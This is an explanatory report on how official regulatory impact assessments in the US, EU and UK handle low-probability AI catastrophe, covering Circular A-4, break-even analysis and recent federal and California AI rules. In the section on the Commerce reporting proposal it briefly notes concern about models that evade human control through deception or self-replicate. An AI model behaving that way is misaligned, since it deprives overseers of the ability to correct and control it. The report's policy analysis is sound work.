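# How official regulatory impact assessments treat low-probability AI catastrophe

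## What an impact assessment is and how a catastrophe would enter it

An impact assessment is an official document that sets out the expected costs and benefits of a proposed rule and its alternatives. US officials call it a regulatory impact analysis. Governments publish these documents before making rules in areas such as food, transport and banking, and they now do so for some rules on artificial intelligence. Unlike most subjects of regulation, AI raises the possibility of a catastrophe, which here means an event caused by AI that kills a very large number of people, ends civilisation or ends humanity. In an assessment, such an event belongs to the tail, the part of the range of possible outcomes that is extreme but unlikely. How analysts treat the tail can determine whether a rule's benefits appear to justify its costs.

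### Who writes an assessment and who checks it

The body that proposes a rule also writes its impact assessment. This is a federal agency in the United States, the European Commission in the EU, and a government department in the UK. A separate review body then checks the assessment.

In the US, Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993, still requires agencies to assess the effects of their major regulations, as Robinson recounts in *Guidance Is Not Enough* (2025). Congress has added only a handful of narrower statutes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking*. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), reviews agencies' rules. Clark (2025), then OIRA's acting head, explained the procedure in *Interim Guidance Implementing Section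 3 of Executive Order 14215* to agencies newly subject to it, such as the Federal Trade Commission. An agency must do the full analysis when a rule may affect the economy by $100 million or more in a year, or may materially harm, among other things, public health or safety. OIRA generally takes up to 90 days to review a rule, and the agency may not publish it until the review ends. The order covers only agencies, so an Act of Congress needs no such analysis. It also exempts rules on military and foreign affairs functions, except those on procurement and on trade in non-defence goods.

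The EU and the UK also assess proposed legislation. Until April 2026, the European Commission was committed to assessing every initiative likely to have significant economic, environmental or social impacts. Now only major new initiatives and substantial revisions need a full assessment, according to Verfassungsblog (2026). The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the EU's review body, gives each full assessment a positive opinion, a positive opinion with reservations or a negative one. For smaller changes it issues recommendations. The Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026) also lets it skip the usual standards in acute emergencies if it publishes a shorter analysis within three months of adopting the proposal. Exceptions were already common. Of 80 ordinary legislative proposals since December 2024, 18 came with an impact assessment, according to a count by the European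 Parliament's research service quoted by the campaign group ClientEarth (2026). An assessment also covers the proposal as the Commission wrote it, and the Commission complains that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, do not in practice assess their own substantial amendments.

Under the UK government's *Better Regulation Framework* (2023), departments must prepare a full impact assessment and lay it before Parliament when a rule's net direct cost or saving to business exceeds £10 million a year. The OECD's *United Kingdom* adds that rules made through primary legislation need one too. Because the £10 million threshold counts only costs and savings to business, a regulation under an existing Act that cost AI developers £5 million a year would fall below it, however many deaths ministers hoped to prevent. The department would need to produce only a proportionate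 estimate.

The UK's review body is the Regulatory Policy Committee. It mostly examines an early version, the options assessment, and sees the final document only for some of the largest measures. Its two ratings are green for "fit for purpose" and red for "not fit for purpose", and it stresses that it judges the evidence and leaves the policy to ministers (Regulatory Policy Committee, 2026). Red ratings are rare, with 6 in 122 according to the Committee's *How the quality of regulatory assessments compares across departments* (2026). The Committee's future came into doubt in April 2026, when the Royal Statistical Society (2026) wrote to the prime minister about reports of the Committee's abolition. It was still working in November, when its chair published a list of departments behind on their reviews of existing rules. *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review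 regulations* (Gibson, 2026) contains the list.

An assessment informs a decision but seldom settles it. OIRA has the most power of the three review bodies, since its head can return a draft rule to the agency if the analysis is inadequate or does not justify the standard chosen. Even so, Executive Order 12866 requires only a "reasoned determination" that benefits justify costs, and acknowledges that some of both are hard to quantify. An agency can therefore justify a rule partly by benefits it has not quantified. Agencies also vary in how well they follow Circular A-4, OMB's guidance on how to do the analysis, and The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis Under the Trump Administration* points to substantial noncompliance.

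### The steps, with an ordinary accident

The three systems differ more in vocabulary than in method. Suppose a chemical depot has a 1% yearly chance of an accident that does £100 million of damage, and the government is considering making the owner install automatic shut-off valves.

Analysts begin by defining the problem. In the US they must say what failure of markets or public institutions calls for a rule, and how serious it is. Clark warns agencies against assuming that the failure exists. The UK government wants evidence that the risk of not regulating is "credible and real". The failure at the depot is a familiar one, in which the owner spends too little on preventing an accident because the neighbours would bear some of the harm.

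The next step is to set the baseline, a forecast of what would happen without the proposed rule. It has to account for changes that would happen anyway, such as owners fitting valves because their insurers require them. Clark wants the baseline grounded in evidence, with numbers where feasible, and allows more than one where that would show an uncertainty. Evidence is easy to find for the depot. Suppose officials have watched 200 similar depots for ten years and counted 20 such accidents. That is 20 accidents in 2,000 depot-years, or a 1% chance per depot each year. The expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss if it happens, is then 1% of £100 million, or £1 million a year.

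The analysts then list the options: no new rule, a voluntary code, requiring the valves, and perhaps something stricter. The Regulatory Policy Committee says departments often neglect the first two.

Officials estimate the effects of each option. Quantifying an effect means putting a number on it in any unit, such as deaths or a probability, and monetising it means putting a money value on it. Suppose the yearly chance of a depot accident is 1%, and an accident would cause £100 million of harm, including repairs, clean-up and injuries. A proposed rule would require valves, and depots with valves have had half as many accidents as depots without. The rule would then cut the yearly chance from 1% to 0.5%, which is a quantified effect, while the £100 million is a monetised one. The yearly benefit of the rule is half a percentage point of £100 million, or £0.5 million. If the valves cost £0.3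 million a year, the net benefit is £0.2 million a year.

Because costs and benefits fall in different years, analysts discount them, reducing later amounts by a yearly percentage to make them comparable with present ones. The net present value is the total of discounted benefits minus discounted costs. Over ten years the valves bring £2 million before discounting, about £1.7 million discounted at 3% a year, and about £1.4 million at 7%. US agencies currently use these two rates. The UK version, the net present social value, counts benefits and costs to society as a whole, including businesses.

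The options can then be compared by subtracting costs from benefits. Comparing the ratio of benefits to costs can mislead, as OMB warned in the 2023 version of *Circular No. A-4*, which it withdrew in 2025. For example, an option that costs £1 million and brings £3 million in benefits has a better ratio than one that costs £10 million and brings £15 million, but the second leaves society better off by £5 million rather than £2 million.

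Last, the analysts report what they could not count. The UK government tells departments to monetise effects where possible, to quantify those they cannot monetise, and in some cases to set out the evidence in words. In its 2023 text, OMB gave much the same order of preference. It added that a money total can mislead when it leaves out something important, and suggested a threshold analysis in such cases. Threshold analysis, also called break-even analysis, calculates how large an unknown quantity must be for a rule's benefits to equal its costs.

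### What a catastrophe would need

Nothing in this arithmetic excludes a catastrophe. The yearly benefit of the valves can be written as

yearly benefit = baseline probability × share of it that the rule removes × loss

which for the depot is 1% × 50% × £100 million = £0.5 million. Now put in invented figures for an AI disaster that kills a million people. If the baseline probability is 0.1% a year and a rule removes a tenth of it, the rule prevents 100 expected deaths a year. With a baseline of 0.001% it prevents one. The inputs multiply, so an error of a factor of 100 in any of them passes straight through to the answer.

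The baseline probability is the hardest of them to estimate, because no AI catastrophe has happened and an analyst therefore can't calculate a frequency from past events, as was done for the depot. Dividing zero events by the years observed would give a probability of zero, but the record is too short to support that estimate. Even if the true chance were as high as 26% a year, ten years would pass without a catastrophe about one time in twenty. Ruling out a chance above 0.1% a year by the same standard would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe, and in the example above, a 0.1% chance is already enough for an expected loss of 1,000 lives a year.

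Those 3,000 years would also have to be similar to one another. The 200 depots were alike and changed little between year one and year ten. AI systems change from year to year in what they can do and in how many people and machines rely on them, so a safe year is weak evidence about the safety of the next year's systems.

Extinction raises a further difficulty that mass death does not, because nobody would be left to record it. Any analyst who looks at the past will find no human extinction there, whether the odds of one were tiny or large, so the analyst cannot infer those odds from that record alone.

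UK departments are supposed to review a regulation by its fifth anniversary, though Gibson counted 40 overdue reviews. A review could replace a bad estimate for depots with a better one, but five more years without an AI catastrophe would barely narrow the range of probabilities. The baseline probability therefore has to come from something other than a count of past catastrophes, such as expert judgement or a model of how one might unfold.

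Estimating how much the rule would reduce the risk is nearly as hard. Officials can't compare worlds with and without a licensing rule for AI, as they could compare depots with and without valves. They must also ask how much of the danger comes from developers abroad whom the rule does not reach.

The size of the loss is easier to estimate for some catastrophes than for others. An analyst can multiply an estimated number of deaths by the value of a statistical life, which is the money value officials give to small reductions in the risk of death that together prevent one expected death. It is less clear that this method makes sense for the end of civilisation, or for people who would never be born.

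Timing affects the estimate in two ways. Discounting makes a loss in fifty years count for less than the same loss next year. The analyst also has to state the period a probability covers, because a 1% chance over a whole century is a small risk, while a 1% chance every year for 75 years gives about a 53% chance that the event happens at least once. Adding up yearly expected losses over many decades works for the depot, which can burn down, reopen and burn down again, but it counts some of the loss from extinction twice, because extinction can happen only once.

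### Not mentioned, described in words, given a number

An assessment may contain none of these inputs, or some, or all. Readers need to tell three treatments of the tail apart.

| Treatment | What the document contains | What reaches the net present value |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | No reference to mass death, collapse or extinction caused by AI, even if the text covers other harms from AI | Nothing |
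| Described in words | A passage that names such an outcome, perhaps as "remote" or "severe", with no figure | Nothing |
| Given a number | A probability, a count of deaths or a money value for such an outcome | An expected loss, if the document has both a probability and a money value for the loss |

People confuse the first two because many different harms are called risks. A document may discuss "safety risks" at length and mean only faulty medical software or biased hiring tools, which are real harms but not the tail. Silence also differs from a judgement that the probability is zero. Both have the same effect on the arithmetic, but an analyst who writes "zero" has made a claim that a reviewer can challenge.

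A phrase such as "low probability, high impact" contains no figure, though it can sound like a measurement. One reader may take "low" to mean one in a hundred, and another one in a million. Such a description adds nothing to the assessment's total, but ministers can still give it weight, and a US agency can cite it when explaining why a rule's benefits justify its costs.

The official order of preference for reporting an effect is money, then other units, then words. This order covers only effects the analyst has already listed, so the scale also needs a "not mentioned" level. Money and other units share the top level because any figure for a catastrophe would be a large step forward.

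Even an assessment that quantifies a catastrophe may put a number on only one input. For example, it might estimate that an AI disaster would kill a million people without estimating how likely the disaster is. The expected loss can't be calculated without that probability.

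## What US guidance asks analysts to do about catastrophes

OMB has issued two versions of Circular A-4, its guidance to US agencies, one in 2003 and one in 2023. The 2023 version has been withdrawn, and the 2003 version is in force today. The 2003 version has no passage on rare and extreme events, while the 2023 version had several, including a footnote on future generations. Neither gives a probability for any catastrophe, including one caused by AI. The withdrawal changed less than one might expect, because the 2003 version permits nearly everything the 2023 version did and is stricter on two points that matter for AI.

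### The 2003 text, its replacement and its return

The refinements OMB listed when it released the 2003 circular included more use of formal probability analysis for important rules where the underlying science is uncertain. The circular stayed in place for two decades. Cordes (2026), one of eight reviewers OMB invited to assess the revision, calls the 2003 circular a durable framework but thinks research on benefit-cost analysis had grown enough by 2023 to warrant a substantial update.

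OMB published a draft revision of Circular A-4 in April 2023. OMB's *Preamble* (2023) explained the proposed changes and asked the public questions about them. The final text, more than 90 pages long, followed in November. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, it applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most final rules only from January 2025. OMB withdrew it in February 2025. Agencies had used it for about eleven months for proposed rules and little more than one month for most final rules, so they had almost no time to try out its passages on catastrophe.

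President Trump ordered the withdrawal in Executive Order 14192, which he signed on 31 January 2025. Section 6(b) instructed OMB to revoke the 2023 text and reinstate the 2003 one. Parts of the Biden-era programme could return under a later president. Graham and Noe (2026) examine which of its changes might last, including those on when an agency should have to do a benefit-cost analysis.

### Events too rare to count

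In the preamble, OMB acknowledged that the 2003 text contains no explicit guidance on "low-probability, high-consequence events" and asked for suggestions. Its examples were major oil spills and airline crashes. Both are easier to analyze than an AI catastrophe because ships and aircraft have had enough accidents for analysts to count.

Agencies had already used break-even analysis and probabilistic risk assessment for such events. In a probabilistic risk assessment, analysts break an accident down into the failures that must come before it and estimate the chance of each. For an AI disaster, an analyst might put a 10% chance on a developer's tests missing a dangerous ability in a given year, a 1% chance on someone then using that ability in an attack, and a 5% chance on the authorities then failing to contain the attack. Multiplying these invented figures gives a yearly probability of 0.005%,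 or 1 in 20,000. Analysts may have evidence about the first step, such as how often testers have missed abilities in the past, even though they have none about the whole sequence. But the method covers only the sequences they have thought of, and each estimate must assume that the earlier failures have happened.

OMB also asked whether agencies should use subjective probability more, a number that expresses someone's informed degree of belief rather than a frequency in past records. Federal analysts generally extrapolate from history. OMB suggested that subjective probability may be more informative when the historical information is poor or has to be projected far into the future; both conditions hold for AI.

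In the final 2023 text, OMB recommended surveying experts to fill gaps in the evidence needed for a probability distribution, which is a list of possible outcomes with the chance of each. The 2003 text already lets analysts use expert judgement in a formal probability analysis, and mentions the Delphi method, in which experts give their estimates separately, see the group's answers and then revise their own. An agency could therefore survey AI researchers and forecasters today about the chance of a catastrophe and include the resulting range in its assessment.

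The agency would have to find that number itself, although OMB has supplied agencies with other numbers that are hard to observe. In 2023, for example, it gave them a value for the elasticity of marginal utility, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. The preamble lists nine studies with estimates from about 0.5 to 4. OMB used their simple average, 1.4, but conceded that a different selection of studies would have produced a different average.

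OMB could in principle do the same for the probability of an AI catastrophe, so that agencies at least wouldn't each have to invent their own. But most of the nine studies drew on how people behave when they work, save or buy insurance, or on what they report about their own satisfaction, whereas estimates of AI catastrophe are forecasts of something that has never happened. These estimates can also differ by far more than a factor of eight, in which case the highest few determine a simple average. If nine experts say one in a million and a tenth says one in ten, the average is about one in a hundred, a probability none of them gave.

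### How far ahead to look

The most direct statement on catastrophe in the 2023 text is footnote 16, in the guidance on how many years an analysis should cover. OMB wrote that when a rule has some probability of preventing a catastrophic event, it "may be appropriate" to consider the long-run effects on others, including future generations, as well as the near-term effects on those immediately affected. If an AI-assisted attack killed a million people and destroyed the government of a large country, the deaths would be the near-term effect, and the long-run effects would include decades of poverty and disorder for survivors and people born later. If humanity went extinct, the long-run effects would include the absence of everyone who would otherwise have lived.

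The footnote's guidance was optional. It also left open how to count people who might never be born, which makes an enormous difference to the size of the loss. The 2003 text has no equivalent of the footnote, though its guidance on discounting discusses future generations.

The main text of the 2023 version has a stronger passage. OMB told analysts not to leave out benefits or costs by "artificially shortening" the period they study when those effects become more uncertain or harder to quantify over time. It also said an analysis generally should not stop just before a change that could turn a net cost into a net benefit. Suppose an AI safety rule costs $100 million a year from the start, but systems capable of causing a catastrophe arrive only in year 12. Before discounting, a ten-year analysis would show $1 billion in costs and no benefit from preventing a catastrophe. A twenty-year analysis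 would show $2 billion in costs but would also include nine years in which the rule might save lives.

The 2003 text also requires the period of analysis to be long enough to cover all the important benefits and costs likely to result from the rule, so an analyst can still object to the ten-year window. The objection is now harder to win, because the guidance no longer bars agencies from using uncertainty as an excuse to stop early, and the agency can reply that such a distant and doubtful benefit isn't "likely".

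The two versions also differ on the baseline. The 2003 text allows that it may be reasonable to expect a world without the rule to resemble the present. OMB commented in the preamble that the circumstances in which this holds "may be somewhat narrow". The 2023 text said that if a harm is likely to grow more severe, the baseline should show it growing.

For AI, the assumed trend in the baseline can change the expected loss more than fivefold. If the yearly chance of catastrophe stays at 0.01%, it adds up to about 0.1% over ten years. If it starts at 0.01% and rises by 0.01 percentage points a year, as systems become more capable and more widely used, the total is about 0.55%. A falling baseline is also possible, for example if developers would improve their safeguards without being required to, and OMB wanted analysts to reflect that too. The 2003 text does not prevent analysts from using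 a rising or falling baseline, since it also describes the baseline as a forecast. But an analyst who uses one has to argue for the trend, while an analyst who assumes no change can cite a sentence in the circular.

### Whose deaths to count

An AI catastrophe would probably harm people in other countries, so analysts have to decide whether to count foreign deaths. Under the 2003 text, they should focus on effects on US citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately.

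The 2023 text kept the focus on Americans in many circumstances but listed cases in which the main analysis could include foreigners living abroad. OMB named four in particular:

- Effects on foreigners are a useful stand-in for effects on Americans that are difficult to estimate.
- They are a useful stand-in for US national interests, such as security or diplomacy.
- Counting them supports international cooperation, because other countries may follow the US example.
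- Legal obligations require or support a global calculation.

A rule on advanced AI could plausibly fit the third case, since the danger comes partly from developers abroad and the US would want their governments to adopt similar rules. Climate policy offered a precedent in 2021, when OMB, as co-chair of a working group on greenhouse gases, endorsed worldwide estimates of climate damage. The group argued, among other things, that American action might induce others to act, and that the available models could not estimate the harm to Americans alone with reasonable accuracy.

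Scholars disagree about this argument, and OMB pointed readers to both sides of the climate debate. Gayer and Viscusi (2016) argue for giving domestic benefits priority, while Howard and Schwartz (2017) defend the global figure on grounds of reciprocity. Opponents of a global count object that American consumers and firms pay for US rules, and that their government should not bind them because others benefit. Supporters reply that if every government counts only its own citizens, each will do too little about a danger they share. For AI, that reply depends on whether other governments would follow the US, and an agency would need evidence that they would.

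The US has roughly 340 million people and the world about 8.2 billion, so counting deaths worldwide instead of only American deaths makes the estimated benefit of preventing human extinction about 24 times larger. A rule that cut the yearly chance of extinction by one in a million would prevent 8,200 expected deaths a year worldwide, including 340 in the US. Even counting only the American deaths, the rule would be very valuable by the standards of ordinary safety regulation. An error in the probability could easily change the estimate by more than a factor of 24.

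Under the 2023 text, an agency that counts benefits to foreigners should generally count costs to them too. The main analysis of an AI rule would then have to include what foreign developers spend on complying with it.

### Uncertain, or hard to quantify?

An agency that doesn't want to put a number on a catastrophe will usually say that it can't be quantified. OMB's 2023 text distinguished effects that are uncertain from effects that are hard to quantify. It defined uncertain effects as ones that may or may not happen, or may vary in size, but whose probability or possible outcomes are at least partly known. Other effects are hard to quantify because nobody can collect the data or because money is a poor measure of them. For example, the explosion of a chemical depot is uncertain but easy to quantify, whereas an insult to someone's dignity may be certain to occur under a rule but impossible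 to price sensibly.

An effect can be both uncertain and hard to quantify. An AI catastrophe is plainly uncertain, but whether it is also hard to quantify depends on the input. Analysts can assume a death toll for a scenario, but they can't look up the probability, and people who distrust expert forecasts will say that nothing is known about it.

When an effect is labeled uncertain, OMB said that an agency should not exclude it simply because its estimate is highly uncertain, and that an estimate based on the available evidence is often more accurate than assuming the effect will not occur. This is the best argument in either version of the guidance for quantifying low-probability catastrophes, since omitting one has the same effect on the total as assigning it a probability of zero.

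Sceptics could cite OMB's instruction to be particularly careful in interpreting effects that are "highly speculative", and its requirement that an analysis of uncertainty be credible, objective, realistic and scientifically balanced. If experts' estimates of AI catastrophe differ by a factor of a thousand, a reviewer could reasonably ask whether an average of them meets that standard. The circular did not define the boundary between "highly uncertain" and "highly speculative", so an agency could have cited it to justify either including AI catastrophe or omitting it. The warning probably concerns how much weight officials place on a figure, because OMB wrote of interpreting such effects, not omitting them.

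Where the science is too uncertain for probabilities, both versions let an agency present a range of scenarios, along with any information that helps readers judge which are more likely. Under either version, the worst case alone is not enough. An analysis that described only human extinction would leave out the smaller disasters that an AI rule might prevent, as well as the chance that no disaster would happen. A better set of scenarios might include no serious incident, an AI-assisted attack that kills 10,000 people, one that kills a million, and extinction.

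Under both versions of the guidance, an agency that gives no figure should explain why it could not quantify the effect, and list the important unquantified effects in a summary table. In 2023 OMB added that it is helpful to outline what data or research would make a number possible, even if nobody can do that research yet. For AI, the outline could include records of near misses or tests of whether particular safeguards work, giving the next assessment a starting point.

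### Where the 2003 text is stricter

The 2023 text used a catastrophic event to illustrate break-even analysis. OMB explained that an agency may have an estimate of how bad such an event would be but find it difficult to assess how much a rule changes the event's probability. The agency can then show how much the rule would have to reduce that probability for benefits to equal costs. If two inputs are unknown, it can plot every combination of them at which the rule breaks even.

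This example fits AI well, and the 2003 text has nothing like it. But the 2003 text is firmer about threshold, or break-even, analysis. It says that analysts "should carry out" one if unquantified benefits or costs are likely to be important, while OMB said in 2023 only that an agency might consider including one. The 2003 text is the guidance in force, so an agency departs from it by describing the avoidance of an AI catastrophe as an important unquantified benefit without giving a break-even figure.

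The older version is also stricter about formal uncertainty analysis, which replaces single estimates with probability distributions and calculates a distribution of results, often by running a model thousands of times with different inputs. The 2003 text requires this analysis for rules with annual economic effects of $1 billion or more. The 2023 text kept the threshold but added that agencies should do the analysis "when feasible and appropriate", which allowed them to skip it in some cases.

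The requirement can fail to cover rules about catastrophes, whose uncertainty most needs formal analysis, because a rule's size depends partly on which effects the agency chooses to quantify. For example, a rule might cost $50 million a year and cut the yearly chance of an AI disaster that kills a million people by 0.01 percentage points, which prevents 100 expected deaths a year. At an illustrative $10 million per statistical life, the benefit is $1 billion a year, so the agency must do the formal analysis. If the agency doesn't quantify the disaster risk, the same rule counts as a $50 million rule and the requirement doesn't apply.

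The 2023 text was more helpful than the 2003 text on irreversible harm. Both discuss the value of waiting for better information before acting. The 2003 text presents this mainly as a reason for delay, because acting at once has a hidden cost if a rule makes firms spend money they can't recover and officials will soon know more. It does tell analysts to weigh the harm that delay could do to health, safety and the environment. In 2023, OMB gave that harm more attention, noting that the cost of postponing a rule may be especially high when the rule protects against irreversible harm.

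Both considerations apply to AI. Officials may well understand the technology better in three years, and a testing regime designed too early could waste money on the wrong tests. But if the catastrophe happens during those three years, the extra knowledge comes too late to prevent it. Which consideration matters more depends on how quickly officials learn and how fast the danger rises, so an analyst who relies on either one has to estimate both rates.

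### What an analyst can still do

Suppose an agency proposes that developers test their most powerful AI systems before release, at a total cost of $1.2 billion a year. Under the reinstated 2003 text its analysts may

- forecast a baseline in which the danger rises or falls over time;
- use experts' judgements to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and how much testing would lower it;
- present scenarios without probabilities if the experts are too far apart;
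- extend the analysis for as many years as important benefits are likely to occur;
- report foreign deaths, separately from American ones.

Because the cost exceeds $1 billion, analysts must also analyse the uncertainty formally. If they don't quantify the catastrophe but consider it important, they should do a break-even analysis. Under the 2003 text, they should generally treat a small chance of a huge loss as equal to a certain loss of the same expected size (an assumption OMB dropped in 2023), but they may depart from this if they explain why.

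The reversal changed little about what an analyst can do, and mainly removed support for doing it. An official at OIRA may object that an estimate of AI catastrophe is too speculative for a government document. In 2024 the agency that wrote the estimate could have answered by citing the footnote on catastrophic events and the warning against leaving out an effect merely because it is uncertain. Now it has to rely on general passages about uncertainty, and OIRA can return the draft. An agency that expects this objection may decide that a sentence about "severe risks" is safer than a figure.

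Executive Order 14192 creates a larger obstacle. For each new rule, an agency must identify at least ten existing rules to repeal, and the savings from the repeals must offset the new rule's costs. This calculation excludes benefits, so the agency in the example would have to find $1.2 billion a year in savings whether it expected its tests to prevent ten deaths or ten million. Rules on national security functions are exempt, which gives an agency a reason to present an AI rule as a security measure if it can.

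The administration has also sped up the review of repeals. In October 2025, OMB memorandum M-25-36 set a presumptive limit of 28 days, instead of the usual 90, for OIRA's review of deregulatory actions. The presumptive limit is 14 days where the agency considers the existing rule plainly unlawful.

Agencies also need to assess the costs and benefits of repealing a rule. In theory, if a safety rule prevents 100 expected deaths a year, the agency should count those deaths as a cost of repealing it. In practice, the agency will probably start from the figures in the original assessment. If that document described an AI catastrophe only in words, the repeal assessment will give the compliance savings in dollars but no figure for the lost protection, and reviewers will have less time to notice the omission.

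## What the analyses of US federal and state AI rules contain

The US Commerce Department proposed two rules on advanced AI in 2024 and issued a third in January 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws aimed at severe harm from AI. The officials who analysed these measures mostly counted paperwork and state spending. The two 2024 proposals and the California legislature's analyses of its law give neither a probability of catastrophe nor a money value for avoiding one.

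### Customer checks by cloud providers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring US cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The Bureau was concerned that foreign hackers rent computing power for an attack and move to another provider before investigators can trace them. Providers would also have to report any foreign customer who trains a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

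The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) estimates costs in detail. Officials listed seven kinds of work, such as learning about the rule, setting up a system for identifying customers and processing reports on AI training. For a typical item, they multiplied the number of firms by the share likely to do the work, the hours it would take and the hourly wage, which they doubled to cover benefits and overheads. They allowed 20 minutes to check a customer and 20 minutes to report a training run. The total was between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year.

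The high estimate is more than 600 times the low one, largely because the Bureau did not know how many firms the rule would cover. The low estimate counts a core group of companies, and the high estimate draws on whole industries that resell cloud services.

The Bureau describes the rule's benefits only in words, writing that the potential costs of attacks are "undoubtedly high" but that it lacked the data to calculate the monetary benefits. The harms it describes are stolen intellectual property and health data, altered files, and attacks that shut down services in critical industries. It names financial markets and satellite control systems as possible targets. Attacks like these could kill people, but the Bureau does not mention deaths. On the three-level scale, the proposal's treatment of catastrophe is "not mentioned".

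A lack of data explains only part of this. Officials who can publish a cost range that spans a factor of 600 could publish an equally wide range for benefits. They could also have done the break-even analysis that the 2003 version of Circular A-4, still in force for this proposal, asks for in such cases, but the benefits section has none. To pay for itself by preventing a hypothetical cyberattack that does $1 billion of damage, the rule would have to cut the attack's yearly probability by about 17 percentage points at the upper cost estimate, but by only 0.03 points at the lower one. The rule is therefore easy to justify if only the core providers have to comply, and much harder to justify if every reseller does.

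The proposal also has no estimate of how much of the risk the rule would remove. Some commenters on an earlier notice in 2021 thought the rule would remove very little, because capable attackers would get around identity checks. Others warned that foreign customers would switch to foreign providers if the government restricted accounts. The seven cost items cover only compliance work, so the total leaves out lost business.

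The Bureau also did not compare the rule with doing nothing, which it called "not a viable alternative" because two executive orders had instructed the department to propose regulations. It rejected an exemption for small firms, arguing that attackers could use any unregulated provider as a way in.

### Reports by AI developers

In September 2024 the Bureau proposed that developers notify it every quarter of any AI training run above 10^26 operations, and that owners of very large computing clusters do the same. Officials would then send them questions, including about the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behaviour in a model.

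This proposal comes much closer to describing catastrophe. The text in the Federal Register (2024) defines the models that concern the Bureau partly by what they might do, such as help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. The Bureau also wanted to know about tests for self-replication. But the proposal never describes what would follow if a model did these things, and the only deaths it mentions are those that could result from accidents with unreliable AI in defence work. Because it names several means of mass death without mentioning mass death itself, it only just belongs under "described in words".

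The Bureau of Industry and Security relied on the Defense Production Act, a law about keeping American industry able to supply the military, so most of its argument concerns whether defence manufacturers will have AI models that are available, reliable and secure. When it announced the proposal, the Bureau called the information it would collect "vital" for making sure that the technology was safe and hard to misuse. It did not estimate how much the reports would improve safety.

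The economic analysis takes up a few lines. The Bureau expected the survey to take 5,000 hours a year across all respondents, and thought that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each. The Bureau did not convert this burden into dollars. Most of the remaining economic text explains that the rule would not hurt small businesses because they do not own enough computing power to meet the thresholds.

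The Bureau labelled the reporting rule "significant" under Executive Order 12866, so OIRA had to review it. But the full analysis was compulsory only for the largest rules, such as those with yearly economic effects of at least $200 million. President Biden had raised this threshold from $100 million in 2023, and President Trump restored the lower figure in January 2025. At an assumed $200 an hour, the reporting rule would cost $1 million a year, one two-hundredth of the threshold at the time. It could have reached the threshold only if the value of preventing a disaster were included, and the Bureau did not estimate that value. The upper cost estimate for the cloud proposal was not far below $200 million. This may help to explain why that proposal, which concerned rented servers, received a much longer economic analysis than the reporting rule, which concerned biological weapons and loss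 of control.

Even a rough break-even figure would have been informative. At $10 million per statistical life, a rule that costs $1 million a year breaks even if it prevents an average of one death every ten years. For a disaster that would kill a million people, the rule would need to lower the yearly chance by one in ten million.

That does not prove the rule worthwhile, because a report prevents harm only if it alerts officials to a danger they would otherwise have missed and they act in time. The 5,000 hours also leave out the costs of that action. The Bureau already had some of the information from a compulsory survey it sent developers in January 2024, so a proper estimate would count only what the quarterly updates added.

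The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule in January 2025.

### The export rule and the foreign affairs exemption

The Biden administration's last AI rule was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025. It expanded export controls on advanced chips and restricted exports of the weights of some advanced models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone would need them to run a copy. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists offensive cyber operations and mass surveillance among the harms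 that concerned the administration.

Executive Order 12866 exempts military and foreign affairs rules from the requirement to weigh costs and benefits, but the exemption does not cover rules on trade in non-defence goods. AI chips are commercial products that also have military uses, and Commerce controls them separately from weapons, so an agency would struggle to argue that the exemption covers a rule on chip exports. The economic case for reviewing such a rule is also strong, because its largest cost is likely to be American companies' lost sales, which could far exceed the cost of the paperwork.

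Other exemptions are wider. Congress has exempted most export control rules from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and take comments before acting. The Bureau of Industry and Security used an interim final rule, which takes effect while the public is still commenting. The rule took effect on publication, but the Bureau gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of it and a year for some provisions. Executive Order 14192, which requires agencies to repeal ten rules for each new one, exempts national security functions and does not exclude trade rules from that exemption. An agency that issued an AI export rule today might therefore avoid the ten repeals but still have to give OIRA a cost-benefit analysis.

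Most of the export rule never took practical effect. In May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule.

### What California's legislators received

Executive Order 12866 and Circular A-4 bind only federal agencies, so state legislatures can pass AI laws without following either. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents.

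The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) sets out what an earlier version of the bill would cost the state. The Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. Another state agency expected to spend $2.5 million planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers that has little to do with preventing catastrophe. The committee's staff noted that a courtroom costs about $1,000 an hour to run, but gave no figure for what developers would spend or for the harm the bill might prevent.

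Legislators then changed the bill substantially in September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes, which were meant to meet opponents' concerns. Among other things, legislators

- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- raised the revenue at which the strictest duties apply from $100 million a year to $500 million;
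- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), written for the final vote, repeats the August spending figures. By then the bill had moved the job of receiving incident reports from the Attorney General to the Office of Emergency Services, but the figures still showed the Department of Justice doing it. The figures also did not change when the bill dropped the audits, because developers would have paid for them. An estimate of state spending could not include the money developers saved or the protection the public lost.

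The Senate staff wrote that someone might use an advanced model to engineer a new pandemic, and that dangerous practices at AI companies could affect "millions, if not billions" of people. This describes the danger more fully than the federal reporting proposal does, and it clearly counts as "described in words". The staff did not say how those people would be affected or how likely this was, so the phrase does not quantify the risk.

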